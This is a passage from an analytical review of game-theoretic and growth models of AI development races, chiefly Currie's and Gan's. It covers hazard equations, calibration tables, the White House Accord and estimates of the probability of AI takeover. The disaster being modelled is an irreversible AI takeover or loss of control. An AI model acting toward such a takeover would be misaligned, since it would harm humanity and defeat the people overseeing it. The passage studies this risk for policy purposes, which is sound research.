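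A planner for both countries would face a hazard of 2 percent for each year of 10 percent growth, so it would never use AI, and each country would keep a life worth 6. When the countries decide separately, each has a 45 percent chance of a life worth 10, or 4.5 on average. This loss comes entirely from the hazard externality, because neither country gains from being ahead.

Jones's planner keeps everything it has gained when it stops using AI. If one country could overtake another, a country that stopped would also give up its position. *Existential Risk and Growth in AI Races* (Currie, 2026) adds two rivals to Jones's model, and in one example they use AI for 139 years instead of 40.

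A single planner can always do without AI, so it never takes a gamble that it expects to lose, unlike the six firms in the simplified version of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model. Jones recognises the limitation of modelling a single planner in his 2025 paper, writing that AI labs' actions have huge effects on others and that the outcome without intervention is almost certainly inefficient. His model has no labs, so it can't be used to estimate that inefficiency.

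Leaving out rivals also weakens the argument that wealth brings safety. When Aschenbrenner posted *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, an early draft of the work with Trammell, on the Effective Altruism Forum, Carl Shulman objected that it treats humanity as making one collective decision. People may take risks because they fear falling behind a competitor, however rich they are. A richer country can spend more on safety research, but it can also spend more on racing, and a growth model with one planner includes no reason to race.

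## Can a race be put inside a growth or takeoff model?

Seven steps turn a model with one decision-maker into a race:

1. Replace the planner with several players, each with its own payoff.
2. Make each player divide its resources between speed and safety.
3. Let work on speed raise capability, and let safety work add to a stock of safety knowledge.
4. Make the hazard rate depend on capability, on how fast it rises and on safety knowledge.
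5. Multiply every player's payoff by the chance that nobody causes a disaster.
6. Add a contest function, so that being ahead brings a larger reward.
7. Solve for the Nash equilibrium and compare it with a planner's choice or the best common rule.

Jones's growth model already includes a hazard and the chance of survival. Splitting his planner into two countries adds players but doesn't add a contest between them. Currie's undergraduate thesis draft from February 2026 adds the contest from the 2013 race model to Jones's model. Gan's paper from November 2026 puts several labs into a takeoff model and covers nearly all the steps, but the labs can't choose how much to spend on safety.

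### Rivals in a growth model

In Currie's model, two teams choose how many years to use AI. One team starts with a lead of Δ years of AI use, and the team with the larger total of lead and use wins. The winner's AI use determines how rich everyone becomes and how likely they are to survive. The loser gets a fraction 1 − b of the winner's consumption, where b represents enmity.

The leader would like to stop where Jones's planner would, but the follower might then overtake it. With logarithmic utility, winning instead of losing is worth −ln(1 − b), however rich the teams are. To overtake, the follower has to use AI for Δ years longer than the leader, which adds a 1 − e^(−δΔ) chance of extinction, where δ is the hazard per year of use. If a year of life is worth v years of consumption, the follower stops trying to overtake when

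v × (1 − e^(−δΔ)) = −ln(1 − b).

In Currie's example, AI adds 10 percent growth and a 1 percent hazard for each year of use, b is 0.3 and the lead is 1.8 years. Winning is worth 0.36, and overtaking adds a 1.8 percent chance of extinction. At today's v of about 6, the follower's expected loss from that risk is only 0.11, so it would overtake. The loss equals the 0.36 value of winning when v is 20. The leader therefore keeps using AI until both teams are rich enough for v to be 20, whereas the planner stops when v is 10.

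| | No AI | Planner | Race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years of AI use | 0 | 40 | 139 |
| Consumption compared with today | the same | 55 times | about 1 million times |
| Chance of survival | 100% | 67% | 25% |
| Expected utility | 6 | 6.7 | 4.9 |

(The draft gives the chances of survival as 0.67% and 0.25%, which are misprints for 67 and 25 percent.)

The race leaves even the winner worse off than if nobody had used AI. It ends only because wealth makes survival more valuable while the gain from winning stays the same, so faster growth shortens it. If AI added 20 percent growth a year, v would reach 20 after 70 years and the race would end. The planner would also stop then, so rivalry would add no danger, though the chance of survival would still be only 50 percent. A longer lead helps too, because with a lead of 3.6 years the leader can stop when the planner would without tempting the follower.

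A more dangerous technology can also make the race safer. If the hazard were 2 percent per year of use instead of 1, the follower would give up at a v of about 10, after 41 years, and the chance of survival would rise from 25 to 44 percent. Expected utility would still fall slightly, to 4.5, because the teams would miss out on most of the growth.

Currie's equation leaves out the extra growth a follower gets from using AI for 1.8 years longer. Including this growth raises the stopping point to a v of about 30, which takes 239 years to reach and leaves a 9 percent chance of survival. The published numbers are correct if the follower starts out about 16 percent poorer than the leader, because the extra growth then only makes up the difference.

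A bigger weakness is that the team that uses AI longest wins, whereas in a real race to build powerful AI, the first team to build it wins. Jones could ignore timing because his planner had no rival. Currie suggests reading AI use more broadly, as anything that increases both speed and risk, such as deregulation. That fits a race better, but then the 139 and the lead are measured in units with no clear meaning.

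Wealth also takes time to have an effect. If the race lasted 18 months and consumption grew by 10 percent a year, v would rise only from 6 to 6.15. Currie doubts that wealth would stop a real race, and expects the rising danger of each further advance to matter more. The draft also concedes that a US promise of enough economic growth for everyone is unlikely to make China stop racing.

In Currie's second model, the race ends when one team has accumulated enough computing power to build AGI. Each team divides its output between consumption, safety research and computing power. A slower race leaves more time for safety research. The leader, modelled on the United States, moves first, and the follower pays 1.6 times as much for computing power. The leader can discourage the follower by buying so much computing power that overtaking would cost too much, or by spending so much on safety that the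 follower finds losing acceptable.

The leader may therefore spend more on safety than a planner would, but AGI still arrives sooner than the planner would choose and with a higher probability of disaster. The economy doesn't grow until AGI arrives, so the teams can't become rich enough before then to lose interest in racing.

### Three labs in a takeoff model

Gan's race starts when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Capability, F, rises from 0 to 1 between these points. The takeoff model comes from *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), Gan's earlier paper about a single developer, and has four main equations, with time t in months:

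- computing power: K = K₀ × 2^(t/6)
- speed of progress: dF/dt = θ × 10^F × √(xK)
- growth of safety knowledge: dS/dt = σ × (0.5 + 0.5√(s/0.05))
- hazard rate: λ = (h + k × dF/dt) × e^(−S).

Each lab's computing power doubles every six months. The lab puts a share x of it into capability research and a share s into safety research, and uses the rest to serve customers. The constant θ sets the overall speed of research. Research speed is also multiplied by 10^F, so the best AI at the end of the takeoff makes research ten times as fast as the AI at the start. Speed rises with the square root of research computing, so a lab has to quadruple that computing to double its speed.

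Safety knowledge, S, grows by 0.086 a month when the safety share is 5 percent. A year of this growth reduces every later hazard to 36 percent of what it would have been. Half of the growth comes from labs studying the models they have released, which needs no dedicated computing power. A lab that moved all its computing power into safety research would therefore learn only 2.74 times as fast.

In the hazard equation, h is the state hazard and k is the step hazard, and both depend on capability. If a lab puts 50 percent of its computing power into research, the takeoff takes 18 months and research becomes 28 times as fast. The lab takes 15 months to cover the first half of the capability range and 3 months to cover the second. Three quarters of the cumulative hazard falls in the second half of the range.

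A lab that does less research arrives later, but the delay is smaller than we might expect. If its research share is x, it arrives after T months, where

2^(T/12) = 1 + 1.83 × √(0.5/x).

Cutting research from 50 to 25 percent delays arrival by only four months, from 18 months to 22, because the lab has more computing power by the time it reaches each level.

### How fast do the labs choose to go?

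Each of Gan's three labs has a stake B that it keeps if no disaster happens, and the winner also gets a prize Π. The prize is three times as large as B, so it makes up half of everything the labs can gain. A lab's payoff is

e^(−H) × e^(−rT) × (B + pΠ),

where H is the average of the three labs' cumulative hazards, r is a discount rate of 0.25 percent a month and p is the lab's chance of winning. The chance of winning is proportional to e^(−κT), the contest function described earlier, with κ at about 0.075. A lab that arrives a year before two equally fast rivals wins 55 percent of the time.

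Gan measures the benefit of waiting by the value of a month, V, which is how much one more month of delay lowers the cumulative hazard. When labs put 50 percent of their computing power into research, the knowledge gained in an extra month lowers the cumulative hazard by about 0.11 and the added exposure raises it by about 0.03, so V is about 0.083, or 8.3 percent a month. V is lower when labs go slower, because they already know much more by the time they reach the dangerous levels.

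Suppose one lab speeds up enough to arrive a month earlier while the others don't change. It gains 0.25 percent because its payoff comes sooner. Its chance of winning also rises by 1.67 percentage points, from 33.3 to 35.0 percent. The higher chance adds 0.05B, or 2.5 percent of the 2B it expects if everyone survives, so the total gain is 2.75 percent.

Speeding up also adds to the danger, but the lab's research causes only a third of the average hazard, so the lab loses V/3. Labs stop speeding up when V/3 equals 2.75 percent, which gives a V of about 8.3 percent. With N labs, and π as the prize's share of the total gains, the condition is

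V = Nr + κ(N − 1)π.

The 8.3 percent has three parts. Discounting accounts for 0.25 percent a month and would also affect a single developer. The hazard externality adds 0.50 percent, because each lab ignores two thirds of the danger from its own speed when it weighs that danger against discounting. The contest adds the remaining 7.5 percent.

Under a common rule, all the labs arrive together, so speed doesn't change any lab's chance of winning. The labs also share the full increase in danger. Their best joint choice is therefore to slow down until V is 0.25 percent a month. The table compares this with racing, and with races that have only one of the two problems.

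| | Share of computing power for research | Length of takeoff | Disaster probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Race, but each lab counts all the danger it adds | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| Race, but speed doesn't affect who wins | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule with at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

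The first row is an input, because Gan scaled the hazard to give a 75 percent probability of disaster at full speed and set κ so that racing labs would choose that speed. The model therefore doesn't predict that a race would be this dangerous. The other rows are its results, and they estimate how much danger would remain if the incentives were different.

The share of the danger that comes from the contest depends on whether we remove the contest before or after making each lab count all the danger it adds. If we remove it first, so that speed no longer affects who wins, the probability of disaster falls by 63 percentage points, which is 91 percent of the gap between racing and a common rule. If we remove it second, that closes only 39 percent of the gap. The average is 65 percent. The order matters because the two problems reinforce each other, since a lab that ignores two thirds of the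 danger will take more risks for any given prize.

Computing power grows about 2,900-fold in 69 months, so even a research share of 0.06 percent, which looks like a halt, ends up at more than three times the computing power the labs used for research at the start of a full-speed race. The common rule therefore works by making the labs wait while computing power and safety knowledge accumulate. It also relies on the assumption that the danger ends when the takeoff does, perhaps because an AI that is still under control helps make its successors safe.

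Adding labs makes disaster more likely, because each lab then has a smaller part of the danger to worry about and more of the prize to take from others. With two labs, the right-hand side of the condition falls from 8.3 to 5.0 percent a month, and the disaster probability drops to 53 percent. With four labs, the right-hand side rises to 10.6 percent a month. The labs then put 95 percent of their computing power into research, the most they can, and the disaster probability is 81 percent.

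This supports Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' case for fewer competitors, although the firms in their model share a fixed pool of resources, while each of Gan's labs has its own. In Gan's calculation, labs working at a given speed produce the same total hazard regardless of how many labs there are. If each lab instead adds a fixed hazard of its own, labs can become more careful as their number grows, as in Polborn's model. The total risk still increases with each added lab, at least up to five, the most Gan tried.

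### Can one lab make a difference?

Suppose one lab cuts its research to 0.06 percent while the other two remain free to choose. The other two slow down only from 50 to 35 percent, and the disaster probability falls from 75 to 57 percent. According to Gan, this is 27 percent of the reduction a common rule would bring. The other two slow down a little because each now expects about half the prize, so a further head start adds proportionally less to its payoff.

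The payoff formula also shows why a lab would be reluctant to do this and why the other labs would be tempted to break a joint promise. The payoffs in the table are multiples of B.

| | Payoff of the lab that acts alone | Payoff of each other lab | Disaster probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three race | – | 0.5 | 75% |
| One lab slows to 0.06% | 0.4 | 1.0 | 57% |
| All three follow the common rule | – | 1.6 | 6% |
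| One lab breaks the rule and returns to 50% | 2.2 | 0.5 | about 40% |

A lab that slows down alone arrives about four years after its rivals and has about a 1 percent chance of winning. Its payoff falls even though everyone is more likely to survive, and its rivals' payoffs double. If all three labs slow down, each gets more than three times as much as in the race, but a lab that secretly returned to full speed would do better still. Gan concludes that a voluntary promise to slow down wouldn't hold.

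That conclusion is less certain than the calculation, because each lab in Gan's model chooses one research share for the whole takeoff and can't respond to what the others do. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms avoid racing because a rival could speed up again, which Gan's labs can't do.

### More safety research

Governments could require labs to do more safety research without limiting their speed. If every lab raised its safety share from 5 to 25 percent and kept its research share at 50 percent, Gan's equations would give a disaster probability of about 46 percent. But because research would then be less dangerous, the labs would raise their research share to 75 percent, and the probability would fall only to 54 percent. The faster racing would cancel about a quarter of the benefit. With a common rule on research as well, the probability would be 4 percent.

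Labs that spend 25 percent on safety and 75 percent on research have nothing left for their customers. A real company is very unlikely to give up all its sales, so the model probably exaggerates how much labs would speed up in this case. Gan similarly finds that when safety research becomes more productive, labs race faster, which cancels 26 to 34 percent of the gain.

### Publishing everything

Gan also considers a requirement that every lab publish its capability findings immediately. All the labs would then work from one shared frontier, so a lab that did more research would also advance its rivals and couldn't get ahead. Its research would change the shared danger and the shared arrival date in the same proportion, so the lab would weigh one against the other as someone setting a common rule would. The labs would choose an average research share of 0.06 percent without anyone setting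 a limit.

Openness works here because labs share their findings, so research no longer helps one lab beat the others. Telling rivals how capable a lab is has a different effect, and usually increases the danger in the 2013 model. Monitoring how much computing power labs use for safety is also different, because it doesn't share their findings with other labs.

The result depends on complete and immediate publication. If labs can publish late, each gets a head start for the length of the delay, and part of the race returns. Any research they keep private gives them another reason to hurry. Gan's model also has two serious gaps as a case for publishing everything. It omits foreign competitors, who could use the findings, and it treats the disaster as a loss of control over AI, which leaves out the danger that terrorists or criminals might misuse what the labs publish.

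### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. President Trump called the one-page agreement "morally binding", according to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. The companies agreed to four layers of safety measures:

- internal controls on their models' dangerous capabilities and alignment
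- an internal team that makes sure the controls work
- an independent outside auditor
- an independent board committee that oversees the results.

The accord is voluntary and has no penalties, though it mentions that laws might follow. Basu reports that Anthropic's Dario Amodei called it only "a start". Deutscher (2026) reports in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* that the companies had already adopted several of the measures.

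The accord doesn't limit how fast the companies develop AI. In Gan's model, each lab therefore gains as much as before from arriving a month earlier, and the race continues at the same speed. Audits could still lower the risk by making labs do more or better safety research, but the labs would respond by speeding up. Making the four layers compulsory wouldn't change this, because each company could still choose its speed.

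Gan doesn't model the audits, so the paper offers no evidence on how well they would work. The audits might also help in a way Gan's model rules out, by alerting rivals to a sprint, as in Fudenberg and Koh's model. But the accord doesn't require companies to publish the auditors' findings.

The companies have also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. Such meetings could raise concerns under competition law, and a common rule on research would raise them more directly, because competitors would be agreeing to hold back their products. Gan suggests treating limits on the pace of research differently from agreements on prices or output, but doesn't claim that an exemption from competition law would be harmless.

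### A rival in another country

A common rule for American labs doesn't bind foreign ones. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan 2026) adds a foreign follower that is six months behind and keeps racing. If the domestic labs cut their research share to 0.06 percent, the follower overtakes them after about 14 months. The lowest share that keeps them ahead until the end is 0.85 percent, but it gives the follower so much time to cause a disaster that the global probability of one is 72 percent. The best constant share is 2.5 percent, which gives a probability of 57 percent, compared with 80 percent if both countries race. The 6 percent in the domestic model therefore depends on having no rival abroad.

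The two countries could agree to pause together, but the agreement becomes harder to keep as computing power grows. At first, a follower working in secret would need 12 months to catch up with a paused leader, because it progresses mostly by copying and has less to copy as the gap narrows. After two years of pausing, it would need less than six months. The leader would then have less time to notice and respond, so deterring a secret programme would take more monitoring. In Gan's example, a 32 percent chance of detecting the programme in time is enough to deter the follower, but after 18.9 months the necessary monitoring costs more than either country gains from the pause. Verified safety research at the leader's level in both countries extends this limit to 25.5 months, and halving the cost of monitoring extends it to 31.8. If the follower had as much computing power as the leader, it could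 catch up in 4.4 months, and the countries wouldn't agree to pause at all unless monitoring became cheaper. Gan chose the national payoffs and monitoring costs without data, so these time limits are only illustrative.

### What is still missing?

Tan's model of preemption also partly combines a race with a growth model, since its players compete for a prize whose value changes over time. But the players choose only when to deploy, so the model leaves out the research and investment that would produce the prize.

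The labs in Gan's model produce their own progress, but they can't change their research shares during the takeoff, even though timing matters a lot. In the model's calibration, a year's pause at the start, with computing power also held fixed, lowers the disaster probability from 75 to 40 percent. Under the same equations, a pause halfway through the capability range would lower it only to about 67 percent, because the labs would spend the year with a much more dangerous system. Labs that could adjust their speed might go slowly early on and faster later, and they could also respond to a rival's lead. Either could change how much danger the race creates.

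The labs in Gan's model also can't change their safety effort, so they compete only through speed and don't face the temptation in the 2013 model to win by taking fewer precautions. Letting them choose wouldn't solve the problem, because serving customers adds nothing to their payoffs and they would move all their customers' computing power into safety research. Another of Gan's papers, *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), asks whether the computing power for safety should come from customers or from capability research. Safety knowledge gained early protects more of what follows, which favours doing safety research early, when computing power is still scarce. That paper models only one developer, so it doesn't show whether rivals would make the same choice.

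The public's gains from AI are missing too. The common rule delays the end of the takeoff by 51 months, so people would wait longer for new medicines and cheaper goods. In the simplified version of Bostrom's argument, a delay that long is worthwhile if it raises the chance of success from 25 to just over 26 percent. The common rule raises it to 94 percent, so the longer wait alone wouldn't overturn the case for slowing down. It could matter much more if the danger at full speed were lower or the delay brought less safety.

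Economic growth doesn't affect Gan's race either. The stakes B and Π stay the same however capable AI becomes, and computing power doubles every six months even if the labs almost stop improving their models. But in GATE, the extra output from automation pays for more chips. If that were true in the race, a common rule would slow the growth of computing power as well as research. Investors might also buy fewer chips if they expected a takeoff of almost six years instead of 18 months. The labs would then take longer than 69 months to finish with the same research share. That would allow more time for safety research but also expose the labs to dangerous systems for longer.

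Currie's first model includes the effect of wealth on caution and Gan's includes a finishing date, but neither has both. A model with both would need output to pay for computing power and the players' stakes to grow with the economy. It isn't obvious whether growth would make the race safer, since richer players would have more to lose in a disaster but could also buy more computing power to race with.

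## Where do the numbers come from, and how much depends on them?

Gan's model of a race between three labs needs more than a dozen numbers. Gan took four of them from a single blog post, assumed others, and fitted the rest so that the model matched the numbers already chosen. The table gives the most important ones.

| Input | Value | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Length of takeoff at full speed | 18 months | blog post |
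| Disaster probability at full speed | 75% | blog post |
| Disaster probability under strict regulation | 40% | blog post |
| Number of labs | 3 | blog post |
| Computing power for capability research | 50% | assumption |
| Computing power for safety research | 5% | assumption |
| State hazard's share of the danger | half | assumption |
| Prize's share of all the labs' gains | half | assumption |
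| Growth of safety knowledge | 0.086 a month | fit to the 75% and 40% |
| Strength of the contest, κ | 0.075 a month | fit to the 50% research share |

### The 75 and 40 percent

The blog post is the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of tentative regulatory proposals that the group wrote in about a week in August 2026. The most ambitious is what the group calls a safety-case regime, in which independent assessors would estimate the risk that each company creates and the government would cap that risk.

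To illustrate the cap, the authors suppose that a full-speed takeoff would last a year and a half and carry a 75 percent chance of an irreversible AI takeover. The regime would lower this to around 40 percent while keeping the United States ahead of China. The authors give these numbers "for the sake of example" and don't derive either probability from data or a model. They write that they are highly uncertain about how fast takeoff would be and how hard it is to make AI safe.

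They calculate that a 40 percent total would mean a risk of roughly 1 percent a month from each of three companies. A 40 percent probability of disaster corresponds to a cumulative hazard of 0.51, which three companies that each add 0.01 a month reach in 17 months. The calculation therefore seems to assume that takeoff lasts about as long under the regime as at full speed. If the regime added a year, each company would have to create less than 0.6 percent a month to keep the total at 40 percent.

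Gan uses the 40 percent differently, as the result of a year's pause at the start of takeoff. The cumulative hazard is 1.39 at full speed and has to fall to 0.51, so a year of learning must cut the danger ahead to about 37 percent of what it was. The pause itself carries a little danger, so the cut has to be slightly deeper, to 36 percent, which means safety knowledge must grow at a rate of 0.086 a month. All the model's results about delay depend on this ratio between two illustrative numbers.

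Gan acknowledges that applying the 40 percent to a pause is an assumption. This assumption probably overstates what waiting achieves, because the AI Futures Project expects the regime to do more than slow companies down. A company under a risk cap would have a reason to withdraw a model that misbehaves, choose safer but less efficient designs and spend more on monitoring. If a year's pause alone lowered the risk only to 50 percent, Gan could not fit the model, because the limit is about 49 percent.

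The two also disagree about when extra time is most useful. The AI Futures Project wants to slow down mainly late in takeoff, when more capable AI can help with safety research. In Gan's calibration, a month of safety research produces the same amount of knowledge at every level of capability, which favours an early pause.

### Other estimates of the danger

Gan also cites Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, who in October 2025 gave the same 75 percent for a takeoff with almost no safety effort. This is weak confirmation, because Greenblatt has worked with the AI Futures Project on a scenario about slowing AI down. According to *The current bottleneck is political will*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, he put the risk of takeover at about 45 percent with roughly today's level of effort and 7 percent under a strong international agreement. By July 2026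 he had raised the 7 percent estimate to about 19 percent.

Gan takes a lower estimate of 25 percent from the forecasting group Samotsvety (2022). Eleven forecasters gave answers shortly before ChatGPT appeared, ranging from 3 to 91.5 percent. Five of them had not been highly engaged in effective altruism, a movement that has long worried about AI, before joining the group, and the combined estimate of those five was 14 percent.

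The 25 percent estimate covers the period to 2100, including futures in which transformative AI never arrives, so Gan considers it cautious for a takeoff already under way. The same forecasters put the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI at 38 percent if somebody develops artificial general intelligence by 2070. That condition is closer to Gan's scenario, though the estimate also covers catastrophes other than a takeover.

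Surveys of AI researchers give lower numbers. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers in October 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. In one question, they asked how likely future AI advances are to cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. The median answer was 5 percent. The mean was higher, at 16.2 percent, because a minority gave very high numbers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) put a similar question to the audience of an event at Harvard, whose median answer before the event was around 50 percent. Slightly different wording and advances in AI since the first survey may explain some of the difference, but people who attend such events are also more likely to be worried already.

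Globaia's *How It Could Go*, a web page that compares published estimates, reports that the median estimate rose to 10 percent in a survey of 1,580 researchers in December 2024. It also reports the results of a 2022 tournament for superforecasters, people with unusually good forecasting records. At the other extreme, *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) cites a press report of an estimate by Marcus Williams of OpenAI.

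| | Probability | Outcome | Period | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project's example | 75% | irreversible AI takeover | an 18-month takeoff | full speed |
| Greenblatt | 75% | AI takeover | takeoff | almost no safety effort |
| Williams | 70% | human extinction | three years | no regulation or coordinated slowdown |
| Samotsvety | 25% | AI takeover | by 2100 | no earlier catastrophe |
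| AI researchers, 2023 | 5% (median) | extinction or severe, permanent disempowerment | no date | none |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | 0.38% | extinction caused by AI | by 2100 | none |

The highest estimate is about 200 times the lowest, but only part of that gap is disagreement, because the estimates measure different risks. A researcher could consistently believe that the overall risk is 5 percent and that a full-speed takeoff would carry a 75 percent risk, if they expected governments to prevent such a takeoff. An unconditional forecast already includes a guess about how hard companies will race, which is what a race model is supposed to work out. We therefore can't use the survey median as the full-speed risk in Gan's model, and averaging the estimates would make little sense.

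### Does the contest explain the speed?

Gan's calibration also has an identification problem, meaning that different explanations fit the same facts equally well. Discounting and the hazard externality account for only 0.75 percentage points of the 8.3 percent a month at which racing labs stop speeding up, and Gan sets the strength of the contest to account for the rest.

The model therefore can't also test whether the contest causes the speed. Real labs may hurry because their investors are impatient, their researchers enjoy the work, or they underestimate the danger. Gan's method would count all of these as part of the contest.

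Underestimating the danger could even lead labs to choose the same speed without any contest. In the model, the value of a month's delay at a given speed is proportional to the cumulative hazard. The table shows how strong the contest must be for labs to choose 50 percent research, depending on how dangerous they believe full speed is.

| Disaster probability at full speed | Value of a month's delay | Part the contest must explain | Effect of a year's lead on the odds of winning |
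|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 8.3% | 7.5% | multiplied by 2.5 |
| 25% | 1.7% | 1.0% | multiplied by 1.12 |
| 11.8% | 0.75% | nothing | none |

Labs that believed the risk was 75 percent would go this fast only in a fierce contest, while labs that believed it was about 12 percent would do so with no contest at all. We can't tell from their speed alone which is true, but the two cases call for different remedies. In the first, publishing research findings would remove the contest. In the second, better evidence of the danger might slow the labs down.

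Even if we knew the speed and the danger, the fit would determine only the product of κ and the prize's share of the labs' gains. That product has to be 3.75 percent a month. A year's lead multiplies a lab's odds by 2.5 if the prize is half of all the gains, by 6.1 if it is a quarter, and by 1.8 if it is three quarters. All three combinations give the same disaster probabilities for the three-lab race and for the common rule, so we can't use either result to choose among them.

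The prize's share of the gains does affect how rivals react when one lab slows down slightly. In Gan's model, they slow down too if the share is more than half and speed up if it is less. Gan assumes exactly half, so rivals don't react to a small change by one lab.

### How far do the results move?

Gan repeats the calculations with many inputs. The last two columns of the table show the contest's share of the gap between the race and the common rule. The second-to-last column gives the share when the contest is removed first, and the last column gives the average over both orders of removal.

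| | Race | Common rule | Contest's share, removed first | Contest's share, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main case | 75% | 6% | 91% | 65% |
| Full-speed risk of 25% | 25% | 4% | 69% | 44% |
| Takeoff of 36 months | 75% | 4% | 92% | 69% |
| Takeoff of 12 months, same κ | 79% | 8% | 92% | 65% |
| Prize a quarter of the gains, same κ | 49% | 6% | 86% | – |
| Safety knowledge grows a quarter more slowly, same κ | 89% | 7% | 91% | – |

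The assumed level of danger matters most for explaining the race. With a full-speed risk of 25 percent, the contest accounts for 69 percent of the gap if we remove it first and 20 percent if we remove it second, so averaged over the two orders it explains less than the hazard externality does. In the main case, the contest's shares are 91 and 39 percent.

This also changes which remedy works better by itself. In the main case, removing the contest lowers the risk far more than making each lab count all the danger it adds. When the full-speed risk is 25 percent, making labs count the danger works slightly better, leaving a risk of about 8 percent compared with about 10 percent when the contest is removed. A government choosing between sharing the prize and charging labs for the danger would need to know which case is closer to the truth.

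The fit fails if the full-speed risk is below about 11.8 percent, because labs would then put more than half their computing power into research even without a contest. The survey medians of 5 and 10 percent are below this limit, though respondents were asked a different question. If the full-speed risk were below about 4 percent, even labs that set a common rule for their own benefit would put at least half their computing power into research, because they would lose more by waiting than they would gain from the extra safety. A planner who also counted the public's losses might still want them to slow down.

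The fit also fails if a full-speed takeoff lasts less than about 13 months, and some of the AI Futures Model's median forecasts, which range from 9 to 18 months, are that short. A shorter takeoff concentrates the same danger into fewer months, so a lab avoids more of it by hurrying through a dangerous level. In a nine-month takeoff, a lab whose rivals put 50 percent of their computing power into research would do better either by almost stopping or by going as fast as possible.

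The labs could still race even if the fit fails. When Gan keeps κ at its main value, labs in a 9- or 12-month takeoff put 95 percent of their computing power into research, the most the model allows.

The disaster probability under the common rule varies much less, from 4 to 8 percent across the rows, but all these cases assume that safety knowledge keeps growing at a steady rate for as long as the labs wait. Over the 69 months of the common rule in the main case, learning cuts the hazard at a given capability and speed to about 1/380 of its original level. The AI Futures Project's two numbers concern only what regulation might achieve during takeoff, and Gan interprets them as giving the effect of a single year of learning.

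If learning followed Gan's equations for two years and then stopped, the disaster probability would be at least about 29 percent at any speed, because the step hazard alone would be that large. If safety knowledge didn't grow at all and full speed still carried a 75 percent risk, slowing down would raise the risk, to about 77 percent if the research share were halved.

### What could be measured?

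Gan's calibration contains no measurements of what labs spend on safety, how much time safety work takes, what a head start is worth or how rivals respond to a delay. Each measurement would replace an assumption or test a result.

An estimate of the value of a head start would be especially useful. If researchers could estimate κ and the size of the prize separately, they could use both to test whether the model predicts the speed labs choose. In the main case, each month of lead raises a lab's odds by about 8 percent, while in the case with a full-speed risk of 25 percent it raises them by only 1 percent. Researchers could use sales data to estimate how many customers move to the lab that releases a better model first, and how many leave when a rival catches up. However, an advantage in selling today's models may be a poor guide to the prize for finishing a takeoff.

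The AI Futures Project estimates that the United States is 4 to 8 months ahead of China in AI capabilities, but it does not estimate the value of that lead. It thinks China would take about a year to catch up if American companies stopped, because much of China's progress comes from copying American models and using American discoveries. Like the 75 percent, these estimates are the group's judgments.

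Outsiders are starting to get data on safety spending. The AI Futures Project reports that many companies have begun sharing risk-relevant information with METR for its *Frontier Risk Report*, and it counts how companies divide their computing power as information of this kind. The Project also warns that regulators would find it hard to separate safety research from capability research, since most projects probably contribute to both.

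Knowing how much labs spend on safety would not change Gan's main results. If the true share were 10 percent instead of 5, Gan would refit the growth of safety knowledge to the same 75 and 40 percent, and the disaster probabilities would stay the same. To predict what a higher safety budget would achieve, we need to know how much additional safety work reduces the danger.

An experiment could measure how much safety work slows AI progress. The AI Futures Project recommends a pilot in which companies devote 5 to 20 percent of their computing power to safety research and publish the results. Regulators could compare the speed of progress before and after. Under Gan's equations, a lab that moved 10 percentage points of its computing power from capability research to safety would at first progress about 11 percent more slowly, and an 18-month takeoff would last about 1.3 months longer. A larger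 slowdown would mean that safety work delays progress more than the equations predict. The pilot would be less informative if companies took the computing power from serving customers rather than from capability research, and it would not capture delays from safety reviews or testing before release.

Rivals' responses to a delay are harder to measure. A company may postpone a model because of a technical problem that its competitors share, or delay a release while its research continues at full speed. An announced pause by one lab would be a better test if outsiders could see how its rivals used their computing power before and after. Researchers could then check Gan's prediction that the other labs would slow down only partly.

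Nobody can estimate the disaster probability by counting past catastrophes. Assessors under a safety-case regime would at least answer the same question about the same company over the same period, unlike the forecasters in the earlier table. METR has already assessed risks at AI companies with their cooperation, but the AI Futures Project notes that METR's report gives no numerical probabilities.
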